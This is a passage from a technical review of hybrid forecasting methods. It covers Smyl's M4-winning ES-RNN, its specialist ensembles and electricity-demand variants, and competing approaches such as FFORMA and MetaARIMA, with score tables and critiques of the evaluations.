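The program multiplies the result by a constant, typically between 50 and 100, and adds it to the loss. A level that grows by a steady 2% per period has no penalty, because its growth rate never changes. If the level alternates between 100 and 104, each change is about 0.039 up or down, successive changes differ by 0.078, and the average square is 0.0062. With a constant of 50, this adds 0.31 to the loss, about six times as much as a 10% forecast error adds. If the level alternates between 100 and 101, the penalty is only 0.02.

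The formula in Smyl's paper uses the values of the series in place of the level. This must be a slip, since no parameter can change the data. A later paper by Dudek, Pełka and Smyl, *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM and Exponential Smoothing Model*, uses the level.

The penalty acts on the parameters of each series, because only α, β and the starting factors can make the level of that series smoother. It limits how freely these parameters can fit a few noisy observations. It resembles partial pooling in this respect, but pulls each series towards a smooth level instead of the group average.

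Smyl considered it conceivable that the entry would not have won M4 without the penalty, but published no scores for a version that lacked it. The exact multiplier mattered little, and Smyl thought that changing it by 50% would not make a big difference. The settings for each frequency were:

| Series | Dilations | τ | Penalty multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1, 6 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Quarterly | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.45 | 80 |
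| Monthly | 1, 3, 6, 12 | 0.49 | 50 |
| Weekly | 1, 52 | 0.47 | 100 |
| Daily | 1, 3, 7, 14 | 0.49 | 100 |
| Hourly | 1, 4, 24, 168 | 0.49 | 10 |

### Daily and weekly series

The method was less accurate on daily and weekly series than on the others, partly because Smyl had concentrated on yearly, quarterly and monthly data, which made up 95% of the competition. But later work confirmed that the method itself had a problem with daily and weekly series.

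Smyl found a likely cause by tracking the smoothing coefficients during training. They were still changing in the last epochs, which suggested that gradient descent was updating them too slowly. Smyl gave them their own learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and made it three times the network's. The coefficients then changed quickly and settled before training ended. Accuracy on daily and weekly data rose to match the best benchmarks, but the fix came too late for the competition.

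The coefficients may have lagged behind because each series' α is learned from that series alone, while the shared weights are learned from every series in the training set. Training on daily data lasted 13 epochs. If each series prompted one update per epoch, its own coefficients received 13 updates, while the shared weights received tens of thousands. A coefficient that stays close to its starting value does little to adapt the model to its series.

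### Bayesian forerunners

The smoothing part of ES-RNN grew out of the LGT ("local and global trend") models that Smyl and collaborators had built by the middle of 2016. These models extended the Holt and Holt-Winters methods, and despite the word "global", each was fitted to one series at a time. The team wrote them in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics. Stan usually draws a large sample of parameter values that are plausible given the data and the modeller's prior assumptions, rather than finding a single best value for each parameter.

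Smyl was also testing neural networks on data from the M3 competition. The networks beat the classical methods on yearly data but not on monthly data, from which Smyl had removed the seasonality with a separate procedure. The LGT models were more accurate than the networks in every category.

Stan and DyNet can both calculate derivatives through almost any formula a user writes. Smyl realised that he could therefore move LGT's treatment of seasonality into a neural network and train the two together. Unlike LGT, which is Bayesian, ES-RNN fits a single value for each coefficient by gradient descent and has no prior distribution to restrain the coefficients of short series.

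### A faster version

Smyl's program handled one series at a time on ordinary processors, with several copies running in parallel. Redd and colleagues rewrote it in PyTorch for a graphics processor, which can perform the same operation on many numbers at once. All series with the same kind of season follow the same formulas and differ only in the numbers, so one operation can update the levels of a whole batch, which held up to 2,048 series in their version. Fifteen epochs ran 322 times as fast as in the original program on quarterly data and 113 times as fast on monthly data. The original was therefore slow largely because it did not process series in batches, not because each series had its own coefficients.

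Because batches were simplest to build from series of equal length, Redd and colleagues cut quarterly and monthly series to 72 observations. They dropped shorter series, which removed more than a quarter of each group, and also left out the penalty on the level. The scores below are sMAPE.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's original | 13.18 | 9.68 | 12.13 |
| Redd and colleagues | 14.42 | 10.09 | 10.81 |
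| Comb benchmark | 14.85 | 10.18 | 13.43 |

The speed figures are more informative than the accuracy scores. The new version scored better on monthly data, but the missing series were the short ones, which are probably harder to forecast, so the score isn't evidence of a better model. On quarterly data, it did worse than the original even with the same advantage, and barely better than the benchmark. For yearly data, it lacked both the attention mechanism and non-seasonal formulas.

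### Monthly electricity demand

Smyl later adapted the method to electricity demand with Grzegorz Dudek and Paweł Pełka of Częstochowa University of Technology in Poland. Their first model forecast monthly demand in 35 European countries and kept Smyl's M4 design for monthly data. Each country had 12 starting factors and two smoothing coefficients, which made 490 local parameters in all. The histories ran from 5 to 24 years, and the test was to forecast the 12 months of 2014.

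The preprint *A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (2020) reports the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the error as a percentage of true demand.

| Model | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Best pattern-similarity model | 4.37 |
| ES-RNN design | 4.48 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.05 |
| ARIMA | 5.65 |
| LSTM | 6.11 |

A pattern-similarity model finds past stretches that resemble the latest one and averages what followed them. The best version also used exponential smoothing to forecast the average and spread of the coming year. It is far simpler than ES-RNN and did at least as well. In the journal version, Dudek and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of model. The LSTM is a weak comparison because they tuned only its state length and left its other settings at their defaults.

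In the journal version, Dudek and colleagues also test what each part of the model contributes. Removing the exponential smoothing raised the error to 4.71%, and removing the shortcuts between layers raised it to 4.74%, while most of the other variants scored between 4.4% and 4.6%. Removing the penalty on the level lowered the error slightly, to 4.39%, but the difference was not significant. Averaging over several models made no significant difference either. They point out that the penalty and the averaging might matter more in a large collection like M4 than with 35 short series.

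The test without exponential smoothing is the most relevant to hybrids, but it removes both the coefficients fitted to each country and the seasonal adjustment, so the network has to handle unadjusted data. Giving all countries the same coefficients while keeping the smoothing formulas would have separated the two effects. Some of the parameter changes during training may have been common to all countries, since α fell and β rose across them and the starting seasonal factors shrank towards 1 in every country. If most of the change was shared, a single pair of coefficients might have worked nearly as well.

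Dudek, Pełka and Smyl also built a monthly model that first splits each series into parts, then forecasts its trend and spread with separate exponential smoothing.

### Hourly demand without fitted coefficients

For hourly demand, the team changed how the model sets its coefficients. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2021), in *ES-dRNN*, let the shared network choose them. At each daily step, it outputs a forecast for the next 24 hours and two corrections, which determine the coefficients for the following step:

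α = sigmoid(−3.5 + correction to α)

β = sigmoid(0.3 + correction to β)

The constants −3.5 and 0.3 are the same for every country. Without corrections, α is about 0.03 and β about 0.57, so the level changes slowly and the weekly pattern changes fast. A correction of −1 to β would lower it to 0.33. The network's inputs include the calendar and recent demand, so it could use such a correction to keep an unusual week from distorting the next week's pattern.

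The paper describes no fitted starting factors either. The smoothing formulas run through three weeks of data before the program counts errors in training, and through 13 weeks before a test. This gives the level and the 168 hourly factors time to settle. Training also now divides the data by the average demand in the past week instead of by the level. The level now only helps estimate the seasonal factors.

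ES-dRNN is a global model in the terms used here. Each country has its own level, seasonal factors and coefficients at any moment, but the network calculates all of them from that country's data using shared weights. Smyl and colleagues call the model "hybrid" and "hierarchical" in the paper's abstract, and later state that it is global. Lim and Zohren's (2020) survey, *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*, describes hybrids as models in which a network generates the parameters of a statistical model at each step. This description fits ES-dRNN better than it fits the M4 winner, whose coefficients stay fixed along each series in the survey's own equations.

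The new design can respond to changes within a series, which a fixed coefficient cannot, but it can no longer treat two series differently when their inputs have been identical. This limitation matters little with 35 countries, because each has thousands of hourly values. The network also receives the logarithm of average demand, which would often be enough to tell a small country from a large one.

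The data covered 2016 to 2018, and the models forecast each day of 2018 one day ahead.

| Model | MAPE |
|---|---|
| Same day of the previous week | 5.08 |
| ARIMA | 3.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.11 |
| LSTM | 2.76 |
| General regression neural network | 2.48 |
| ES-dRNN, one model | 2.36 |
| ES-dRNN, average of 100 models | 2.23 |

The general regression network, another pattern-similarity method, was the strongest of the 13 competing models. A single ES-dRNN had an error about 5% lower, and the average of 100 ES-dRNNs had an error about 10% lower. The second comparison is less fair, because averaging many models usually reduces error by itself. The scores show that the whole design works well on this problem. They don't show whether smoothing coefficients fitted to each country would have done better or worse, because none of the competitors differs from ES-dRNN only in how it sets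 those coefficients.

The next version added an attention mechanism that gives each input a weight and recalculates the weights every day. In *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Smyl, Dudek and Pełka report a MAPE of 2.28 for one model and 2.20 for an average of five, compared with 2.33 and 2.25 for ES-dRNN. Both gains are about 2%, and in a statistical test, the new average was significantly more accurate than every other model. But the gains are small, and the score of a single ES-dRNN had itself moved from 2.36 to 2.33 between the two papers.

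In later work, the network continued to set the coefficients. Smyl, Oreshkin and colleagues (2024), in *Any-Quantile Probabilistic Forecasting of Short-Term Electricity Demand*, extended the model to forecast any chosen quantile, such as the level that the next hour's demand has a 95% chance of staying below. Grid operators can use such forecasts to decide how much reserve capacity to hold. During training, the program picks a random quantile level for each example, gives it to the network as an extra input and uses it as τ in the pinball loss. The same network can then forecast the median, the 95% quantile or any quantile in between.

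A further extension adds information from other series. In a talk, *Prognozowanie zapotrzebowania na energię elektryczną*, Dudek (2024) described a model with two tracks. A "context track" processes a set of representative series and passes the result to the main track as additional inputs.

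## Networks that specialise in the series they forecast best

A forecaster can also localise a global model by training several copies of it on different parts of the collection. In *Ensemble of Specialized Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Smyl (2017) proposed an ensemble of specialists, in which each network trains mainly on the series it already forecasts better than the others do. The idea came from a talk by Sven Crone, who had made networks differ by giving them different input features. Smyl kept the inputs and design the same and varied only which series each network trained on.

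### The algorithm

With the settings of the 2017 experiment, the steps are:

1. Create seven networks of the same design and assign a random half of the series to each.
2. Train each network for one epoch on its own series.
3. Measure every network's average error on the past of every series, including series it did not train on.
4. Rank the seven networks for each series, and assign the series to the best two.
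5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average error on held-back values starts to rise.
6. Forecast each series with the average of its best two networks.

The networks keep their weights from one epoch to the next, so a network that does well on a series and trains on it again probably gets better at it. With 1,428 series, each network starts with 714. After the first ranking, each series is assigned to two of the seven networks, so a network has 408 series on average, though the groups can be of any size.

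The algorithm adapts to each series only by choosing two of seven networks, which gives 21 possible pairs. It fits no smoothing coefficients or other numbers to individual series. This adjustment is much coarser than that of ES-RNN, which fits 14 parameters to each monthly series.

### One reassignment

Suppose there are three networks and four series. In the first epoch, network 1 trained on A and B, network 2 on C and D, and network 3 on A and D. The program then measures these errors:

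| Series | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Networks for the next epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 12 | 1 and 3 |
| B | 16 | 13 | 15 | 2 and 3 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 12 | 1 and 2 |
| D | 20 | 17 | 14 | 2 and 3 |

Network 1 trained on B but has the highest error on it, so B moves to networks 2 and 3, which had not trained on it. Network 1 gains C, where its error is almost as low as network 2's. In the next epoch, network 1 trains on A and C, so its weights no longer have to fit B too. Network 2 has the lowest average error over all four series, 13, but it doesn't get A because both other networks have lower errors on it.

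If training stopped here, the forecast for A would be the average of the forecasts from networks 1 and 3. The errors of the chosen pairs average 12.25 over the four series, which is lower than the average error from using network 2 for every series. But the program picked the lowest errors in each row, so this average would look good even if the differences were due to chance. The method helps only if the ranking also holds for future values.

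### Why not ordinary clustering

One way to create specialists is to cluster the series and train one network on each cluster, but Smyl objected that the standard measures of similarity may have little to do with forecasting. For example, series A and B from the earlier example of a shared coefficient have the same mean and variance. Clustering by these two features would put them together, although the right coefficient is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. Sorting series by origin may not help either, because series from unrelated sources can behave alike.

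Ranking networks by their errors needs no separate measure. It relies on what Smyl later called continuity, the hope that a network that forecasts the past of a series well will also forecast its future well. This can fail if the series changes. It can also fail because Step 3 measures errors on the same past values that the networks train on, so a network may rank highly on a series partly because it has overfitted it. The program then assigns the series to that network again, and the network may overfit it further.

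In their version of the algorithm, Godahewa and colleagues rank the networks by how accurately they forecast held-back values at the end of each series, which none of the networks has trained on. This ranking depends on a single stretch of each series, whereas Smyl's averages the errors over the whole training part. An unusual final year could therefore cause a series to be assigned to the wrong networks.

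A recurrent network carries its state from step to step, so the whole series has to go to the same specialist. Smyl pointed out that networks without a state could specialise in parts of a series. In one example, the third network was best at the first step, the second network at the next two and the seventh at the rest.

### The 2017 experiment

Smyl tested the method on the 1,428 monthly series of the M3 competition, forecasting 18 months ahead. These were the networks that preceded ES-RNN, with two LSTM layers each and no exponential smoothing inside them. The program divided each window of seasonally adjusted data by a recent smoothed value. Smyl compared the results with those of other methods on the same series:

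| Method | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| ARIMA | 14.98 |
| Unspecialised networks, weighted average | 14.35 |
| Exponential smoothing | 14.15 |
| Specialised networks, weighted average of the best two | 13.99 |
| Average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 13.91 |
| Theta | 13.89 |
| Smyl's own smoothing model, fitted to each series | 13.72 |
| Bagged exponential smoothing | 13.64 |

Specialisation lowered the error by 2.5%. The weighted average gives more influence to the network with the lower training error. A plain average of the best two networks scored 14.09, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, so the gain is much larger than the random variation. However, Smyl also lists a score of 14.15 for a single network. If that network trained on all the series, the unspecialised ensemble was a weak baseline, and specialisation gained only about 1% over a single network.

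Even the specialised networks did slightly worse than Theta, the most accurate method on these series in the original competition. Theta is roughly simple exponential smoothing plus half of the series' long-run trend. The comparison also slightly favours the networks, because Smyl used the last 18 months of each series both to decide when to stop training and to calculate the scores. Smyl acknowledged that this was not proper backtesting. The M3 entrants had to forecast those months without seeing them.

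Bagged exponential smoothing is also a local method, but it averages many forecasts for each series. The method, described in *Bagging Exponential Smoothing Methods using STL Decomposition and Box-Cox Transformation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Benítez, 2014), splits a series into trend, seasonality and remainder, and builds artificial versions of the series by resampling the remainder in blocks of 24 months. It then fits exponential smoothing to each version and averages the forecasts. In the paper's test on the M3 monthly series, this lowered the error from 14.22 to 13.74, a 3.4% reduction. Averaging within each series therefore improved exponential smoothing by about as much as specialisation improved the networks, without using information from other series.

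Dantas and Cyrino (2017), in *Bagging-Clustering Methods to Forecast Time Series*, reran a later version of bagging and got 13.65, almost exactly the score in Smyl's table. They also tried a version that clusters the artificial series and keeps those from each cluster whose forecasts did best on held-back values, so that the averaged forecasts are less alike. It scored 13.62, so choosing by past accuracy added very little in this case.

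Networks have improved since then. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) found that combinations of deep networks beat most statistical methods on the M3 data, especially on monthly series, though they took far more computing time. Their largest ensemble combined 200 networks of four designs. Every network trained on the whole dataset, so these gains did not come from networks specialising in particular series.

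### Choosing the right specialist

Smyl also calculated how accurate the forecasts would have been if someone had known in advance which network would do best on each series. The table compares this perfect choice with rules a forecaster could use in practice.

| How the forecast is made | Specialised | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice of one network | 11.46 | 13.47 |
| Network with the lowest average past error | 14.37 | – |
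| Network that was best at the last training point | 14.51 | 14.30 |
| Weighted average | 13.99 | 14.35 |

The score of 11.46 is far better than that of any method in the experiment, but much of the advantage could be luck, so even a good selector might not reach it. Suppose seven networks are equally good, and their errors on any series vary independently around 14.2, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of the seven errors will then average about 11.5, although nobody could have predicted which network would produce it. Specialisation did make the networks' forecasts differ more from each other, since perfect choice gained much less with the unspecialised networks.

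Smyl tried three ways of learning the choice with a second network, and none of them worked:

- The second network received the forecasts of all the specialists as extra inputs and produced the final forecast.
- It recommended one specialist for each forecast.
- It produced a weight for each specialist.

Simple rules worked better, and averaging two networks beat choosing one. When the program used only the network that was best at the last training point, specialisation raised the error from 14.30 to 14.51. This makes sense because, if the rule picks the wrong network, a specialist trained on other kinds of series will forecast worse than a generalist.

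Researchers still pursue learned selection in models called mixtures of experts. A gating network uses the input to select expert networks and combine their outputs, and it is usually trained together with them. According to the survey *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* (2026), the idea is old, but large language models have revived it. The gate can choose again for each observation or short stretch of a series. Because the choice depends only on the input, the model can forecast a series it has never trained on, whereas Smyl's algorithm needs each network's past errors on that series.

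A gate can still divide the data in ways that don't help. *AME-TS* (2026) argues that adding experts is not enough and that the choice between them should depend on patterns that matter for forecasting. Its model first estimates a profile of the series' structure from the raw data, then uses the profile to guide the gate. The argument is close to Smyl's objection to ordinary clustering, but the solution differs.

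### Specialists in the M4 entry

In ES-RNN, each specialist had its own network weights and its own smoothing coefficients for each series. The same series could therefore have a fast-moving level in one specialist and a slow-moving level in another.

Smyl used specialists for the yearly, daily, hourly and weekly series of M4, which made up 28,000 of the 100,000 series. Each pool had five models instead of seven, and each series went to the four models that forecast it best, or the best three for weekly point forecasts. This is much weaker specialisation than in 2017. With four out of five, a model trains on 80% of the series on average, and each series is excluded only from the training of the model that forecasts it worst.

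Specialists needed too much computing time for monthly and quarterly data, because each series would have had to pass through four of the five models in every training epoch. Smyl instead used the simple split into halves, so each series passed through only one model per epoch, and that model also forecast it. Smyl called this a kind of bagging. The split ignored which model forecast a series better, so it did not train the models to specialise. As 72% of the series used this method, specialists can explain only part of the winning score.

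The evidence for using specialists elsewhere was also limited. Smyl tried both methods on the yearly data, but chose specialists for the daily, weekly and hourly data without testing the alternative, believing they ought to do better. In the 2020 paper, Smyl reported a gain of around 3% in the M3 experiment and warned that it was not stable, because it depended on the data and the quality of the models. Godahewa and colleagues later got a gain of about 1% over an ordinary ensemble on the same M3 series.

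### Clustering by forecast accuracy

López-Oriona, Montero-Manso and Vilar (2023), in *Time series clustering based on prediction accuracy of global forecasting models*, use a similar cycle of training and reassignment to cluster series. Their method divides the series at random into K clusters and fits a global model to each. It then moves every series to the cluster whose model forecasts it with the lowest error, refits the models, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. Each series gets its forecast from its cluster's model alone, without averaging. They present this use of forecast error to measure similarity as new, although Smyl had ranked networks in much the same way to build an ensemble.

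The first example uses hourly counts of pedestrians on a street in Melbourne and treats each of 363 days as a separate series. With two clusters and linear models, the method largely separated working days from weekends without calendar information. The average error for the last five hours of the day fell 31%, from 535 pedestrians with one model to 370 with two.

They also simulated collections with three known groups, in which each value was a weighted sum of the previous four plus noise. To measure how well each method recovered the groups, they used the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one. These are the results with 20 series in each group:

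| Basis for clustering | 50 values per series | 400 values per series |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of global models | 0.988 | 0.881 |
| Coefficients of local models | 0.331 | 0.877 |
| General features of the series | 0.216 | 0.732 |

The advantage is greatest for short series, whose local coefficients are hard to estimate. The poor result for general features also supports Smyl's doubts about ordinary clustering, at least for data of this kind.

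Most of these simulations measured accuracy on the same values the models had been fitted to. In a harder simulation with 100 values per series and five series per group, switching to held-back values lowered the index from 0.933 to 0.744, because it left less data for both fitting and comparing. López-Oriona and colleagues still recommend held-back values for complex models, which overfit more easily. Their advice applies more to Smyl's networks than to their own linear models.

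The forecaster also has to choose the number of clusters. In the journal version, López-Oriona and colleagues (2025) recommend the number that gives the most accurate forecasts. The 2023 paper tested this rule on collections with three true groups of five series each. In 37% of the trials, the rule selected three clusters and the correct number of past values. In another 55%, it selected the correct number of past values but four to six clusters. The extra clusters did little harm to the forecasts. More complex global models generally need fewer clusters, because each model can handle more of the differences between series.

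On the M3 monthly series, the method lowered sMAPE by 4.4%, from 12.47 with one global model to 11.92. Clustering by general features gave 12.26, and random clusters gave no improvement. These scores are not comparable with Smyl's because the forecasts covered only five months. They are also somewhat optimistic, since each is the best result over many combinations of cluster count and number of past values. The options included a single cluster, so the method could not score worse than one global model.

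On yearly and monthly tourism data, even the best setting lowered MASE by less than 1%. With two or more clusters, the method did worse than splitting the series at random. López-Oriona and colleagues suggest that the final months or years of many of these series may have differed from the earlier data, which would make past accuracy a poor guide to the right model.

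## What the M4 competition showed about hybrids

ES-RNN had the best overall score in M4, and the runner-up also combined shared and local parameters, but in a different way. The organisers concluded that hybrids and combinations of methods were the most promising direction for forecasting. But the winning entry differed from its rivals in many ways besides its per-series parameters, and within a year a network without them had a better score on the same data.

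### The contest and the scores

M4 opened on 1 January 2018, with €27,000 in prize money. The organisers drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. Entrants had to forecast all of them with histories of very different lengths:

| Series | Number | Periods to forecast | Shortest history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 |
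| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 |

SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) counts 49 competitors, eight of whom used machine learning, alone or with traditional methods. The main ranking used OWA. Oreshkin and colleagues list the best entry of each type:

| Entry | Rank | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN | 1 | 11.374 | 0.821 |
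| FFORMA: local forecasts with learned weights | 2 | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| ProLogistica: weighted average of statistical methods | 3 | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 8 | 11.986 | 0.861 |
| Comb benchmark | – | 12.555 | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 23 | 12.894 | 0.915 |

ES-RNN, the winner, had a MASE of 1.536 and beat Comb by 9.4% in sMAPE and 8.6% in OWA. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that the top sixteen methods beat Comb by an average of 4.49% in sMAPE, about half of ES-RNN's margin.

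To score each 95% interval, the organisers took its width, added 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, if it did, and divided the total by the scaling factor used in MASE. Before this division, an interval from 90 to 110 scores 20 if the true value is 105 and 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 if it is 113. Lower scores were better, so an entrant could gain nothing by making every interval enormous. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), the two methods with the best point forecasts, one of which was ES-RNN, were also remarkably successful at setting the intervals. Makridakis and Petropoulos knew of no earlier method that had estimated uncertainty so precisely.

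### Results by frequency

The overall score conceals one clear failure. Cawood and van Zyl (2022), in *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*, give the OWA of ES-RNN and several standard methods for each frequency:

| Series | ES-RNN | Comb | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.892 |
| Quarterly | 0.847 | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| Monthly | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.903 |
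| Weekly | 0.864 | 0.944 | 0.925 |
| Daily | 1.046 | 0.981 | 1.047 |
| Hourly | 0.440 | 1.556 | 0.577 |

On daily data, ES-RNN did worse than both Comb and Naive2, which has an OWA of 1 by definition. Smyl later traced this problem to smoothing coefficients that learned too slowly. Daily series were only 4% of the total, so matching Comb on them would have lowered ES-RNN's overall OWA by only about 0.003.

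ES-RNN had lower error than FFORMA on yearly data (0.778 versus 0.799) and monthly data (0.836 versus 0.858). The two tied on quarterly data at 0.847. FFORMA did slightly better on the weekly, daily and hourly series taken together (0.914 versus 0.920).

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series made up 95% of the collection, so they largely decided the ranking. Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, re-ranked the top 25 methods, weighting all six frequencies equally. Maciej Pawlikowski's ProLogistica entry then came first, FFORMA second and ES-RNN third. When Mallona repeated this ranking six times, leaving out one frequency each time, ES-RNN stayed third in four runs. The hourly data influenced the overall ranking most, and leaving them out moved one method by 13 places.

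Equal weighting is also odd, because it counts one hourly series as much as 116 monthly ones. Neither ranking is the natural one, so forecasters should look at the results for the frequency they need to forecast. A company with monthly sales data has good reason to care about ES-RNN's monthly score and little reason to care about its position in either overall table. The M4 entry would have been a poor choice for daily data.

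### FFORMA: shared weights for local forecasts

The runner-up mixed shared and local parameters in almost the opposite way. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *FFORMA*, let ordinary local models make the forecasts and trained a shared model to decide how much weight each one should get. The procedure was:

1. Hold back the end of every series and fit nine forecasting methods to the rest, one series at a time. The methods included ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta, naive forecasts and a small neural network.
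2. Measure each method's error on the held-back values of each series.
3. Calculate about 40 features of each series, such as the strength of its seasonality and the correlation between successive values.
4. Train a model on all the series to turn these features into nine weights.
5. Produce the nine forecasts for the actual test period and average them with the weights.

The shared model in step 4 consists of decision trees. A tree sorts the series with yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether seasonality is stronger than some threshold, and assigns scores to each resulting group. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to reduce the error that remains. The program converts the total scores into weights that add up to 1:

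weight of method m = exp(score of m) / sum of exp(score) over all methods

Training minimises the weighted average of the methods' errors. Its derivative with respect to one method's score is simple:

derivative = weight of m × (error of m − weighted average error)

Suppose three methods have errors of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 on a series and start with equal weights. The weighted average error is 1.07. Its derivatives with respect to the methods' scores are −0.09, −0.02 and 0.11, so training raises the first score, raises the second slightly and lowers the third. If the scores reach 1, 0.5 and −0.5, the weights become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the average error falls to 0.94. Forecasts of 110, 104 and 120 would then combine to about 109.

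The combined forecast can have a smaller error than this average. If one method is 5 too high and another is 5 too low, each has an error of 5, but the equal-weighted average of their forecasts is exactly right.

FFORMA is a hybrid here because each local model has parameters fitted to one series, while all series share the same trees. The combination weights also differ between series, but they are not per-series parameters, because the trees calculate them from each series' features. A new series therefore gets its weights without retraining. FFORMA trains the local models and the trees separately, whereas ES-RNN trains the smoothing coefficients and the network together.

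Smyl had failed to train a network to choose among specialists in the M3 experiment. Learned weights may have worked for FFORMA because its trees had 100,000 series to learn from instead of 1,428, or because its nine methods probably differed from one another more than Smyl's seven networks, which shared one design.

FFORMA achieved most of ES-RNN's improvement over Comb without a shared forecasting network. ES-RNN improved on Comb's OWA by 0.077 and FFORMA by 0.060, or 78% as much. The ProLogistica entry achieved 74% of ES-RNN's gain with a weighted average of statistical methods. Combining forecasts was clearly valuable in M4, where 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches.

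Cawood and van Zyl later put ES-RNN itself into a FFORMA-style pool, alongside ARIMA, Theta, Comb and damped exponential smoothing. Averaged over the yearly, quarterly and monthly results, the OWA was:

| Method | OWA |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the five forecasts | 0.847 |
| ES-RNN alone | 0.825 |
| The method with the highest learned weight | 0.798 |
| Average with learned weights | 0.788 |

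The plain average was worse than ES-RNN alone, so the gain came from learning where each method does well. However, Cawood and van Zyl trained the weights on errors from the M4 test period, using nine tenths of the series to set the weights for the remaining tenth. M4 entrants could not do this because they had no values from that period for any series. The scores show that ES-RNN's strengths vary with the features of a series, but are too favourable to compare with the competition ranking.

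In *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, Ankile and Krange (2022) also beat FFORMA on the M4 data. They used a more varied pool of models and generated the features automatically.

### Choosing a local model from past experiments

A recent method uses shared learning earlier in the process, to decide the form of the local model. An ARIMA model forecasts from past values and past forecast errors, often after replacing the values with their changes from one period to the next. Its configuration specifies how many past values and errors it uses and how many times to take differences. AutoARIMA, the usual program for choosing a configuration, searches for a good one for each series without using results from earlier series.

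In *MetaARIMA*, Cerqueira, Inácio and Soares (2026) trained a model to make this choice. They tried 400 configurations on each monthly and quarterly M4 series and 50 on each yearly one, almost 30 million fits in total. For each series, they marked the 25% of configurations with the lowest errors on held-out values. They then trained boosted trees to predict from 42 features which configurations would be in that group.

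For a new series, the program shortlists 25 configurations, favouring those with high predicted scores that don't all tend to fail on the same series. It fits them to a short, recent stretch of the new series, discards the worse half, doubles the length of the stretch and repeats until one is left. The final model's coefficients come from the new series alone. Cerqueira and colleagues describe this as a hybrid of global and local methods, although the final model is an ordinary local one.

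Cerqueira and colleagues tested the method on nine collections from the M1, M3 and tourism competitions, none of which they had used for training. It had a lower MASE than AutoARIMA on seven. The gains were 3% to 5% on monthly data and about 8% on two of the three quarterly collections. An automatic version of Theta was better on every yearly collection. They suggest that short yearly series provide too little information for the features and that there is less to gain from choosing well among 50 configurations.

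When the program chose its shortlist only for variety, ignoring the predicted scores, accuracy became very poor. This suggests that the shared knowledge matters, but the baseline is weak because a list chosen only for variety will include some strange models. On monthly data from two of three collections, MetaARIMA did better than the foundation models Moirai 2 and TimesFM and matched or came close to Chronos-2.

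### The pure machine-learning entries

None of M4's six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2. The six ranked 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th out of 60. The best of them, by B. Trotta, had an OWA 2% worse than Comb's.

The poor results of the six "pure machine learning" entries, even beside ES-RNN's win, are weak evidence that a neural network needs a statistical model, perhaps one with parameters for each series. The organisers classified entries by type of technique, so "pure machine learning" covers both a network fitted to one series and a network trained on all of them. The six entries therefore did not test global models against hybrids. Six is also a small sample, and a poor result may reflect data preparation or the entrant's experience as much as the type of model.

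Makridakis and Petropoulos thought the most important single reason for the improvement in M4 was the arrival of full-time forecasting specialists, many of them skilled programmers. Computing power also contributed. One participant told them of running five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method, which led to a huge electricity bill.

### Were per-series parameters the reason?

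Besides its local parameters, ES-RNN had a network tuned to each frequency, averaging over many training runs, and specialist models for 28% of the series. It beat FFORMA by only 2% in OWA, and several of these features could each have produced a gain that large. Specialisation had improved results by about 2.5% in Smyl's M3 experiment, and averaging 100 models improved them by more than 5% in the later work on hourly electricity demand.

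An ablation, which removes one part of a model and keeps the rest, could separate these effects. For monthly data, it would replace the 48,000 pairs of smoothing coefficients with one shared pair and calculate the starting seasonal factors by a fixed rule, leaving everything else, including the averaging, unchanged. Smyl's paper contains no such test. Redd and colleagues changed several parts at once. The closest test, on monthly electricity demand, removed the seasonal adjustment together with the fitted coefficients.

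*Industrial Forecasting with Exponentially Smoothed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls the combination of exponential smoothing and recurrent networks promising "but poorly understood". That was a fair description two years after the competition, and later comparisons have not settled the matter. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) includes a benchmark on 2,400 monthly and 1,200 quarterly series, in which ES-RNN came first on every measure:

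| | ES-RNN | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly MASE | 0.870 | 1.514 |
| Monthly sMAPE | 15.7 | 32.0 |
| Quarterly MASE | 1.097 | 1.995 |
| Quarterly sMAPE | 10.5 | 17.6 |

The plain network ranked eleventh or twelfth each time. Its gap from ES-RNN is too large to credit to smoothing coefficients alone. ES-RNN also adjusts for seasonality, rescales by the level and uses a more elaborate network, and any of these could account for much of the difference. ARIMA, a local method, had a monthly MASE of 0.897, only 3% above ES-RNN's, so the plain network's poor performance is the more striking result.

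### A global network with a better score

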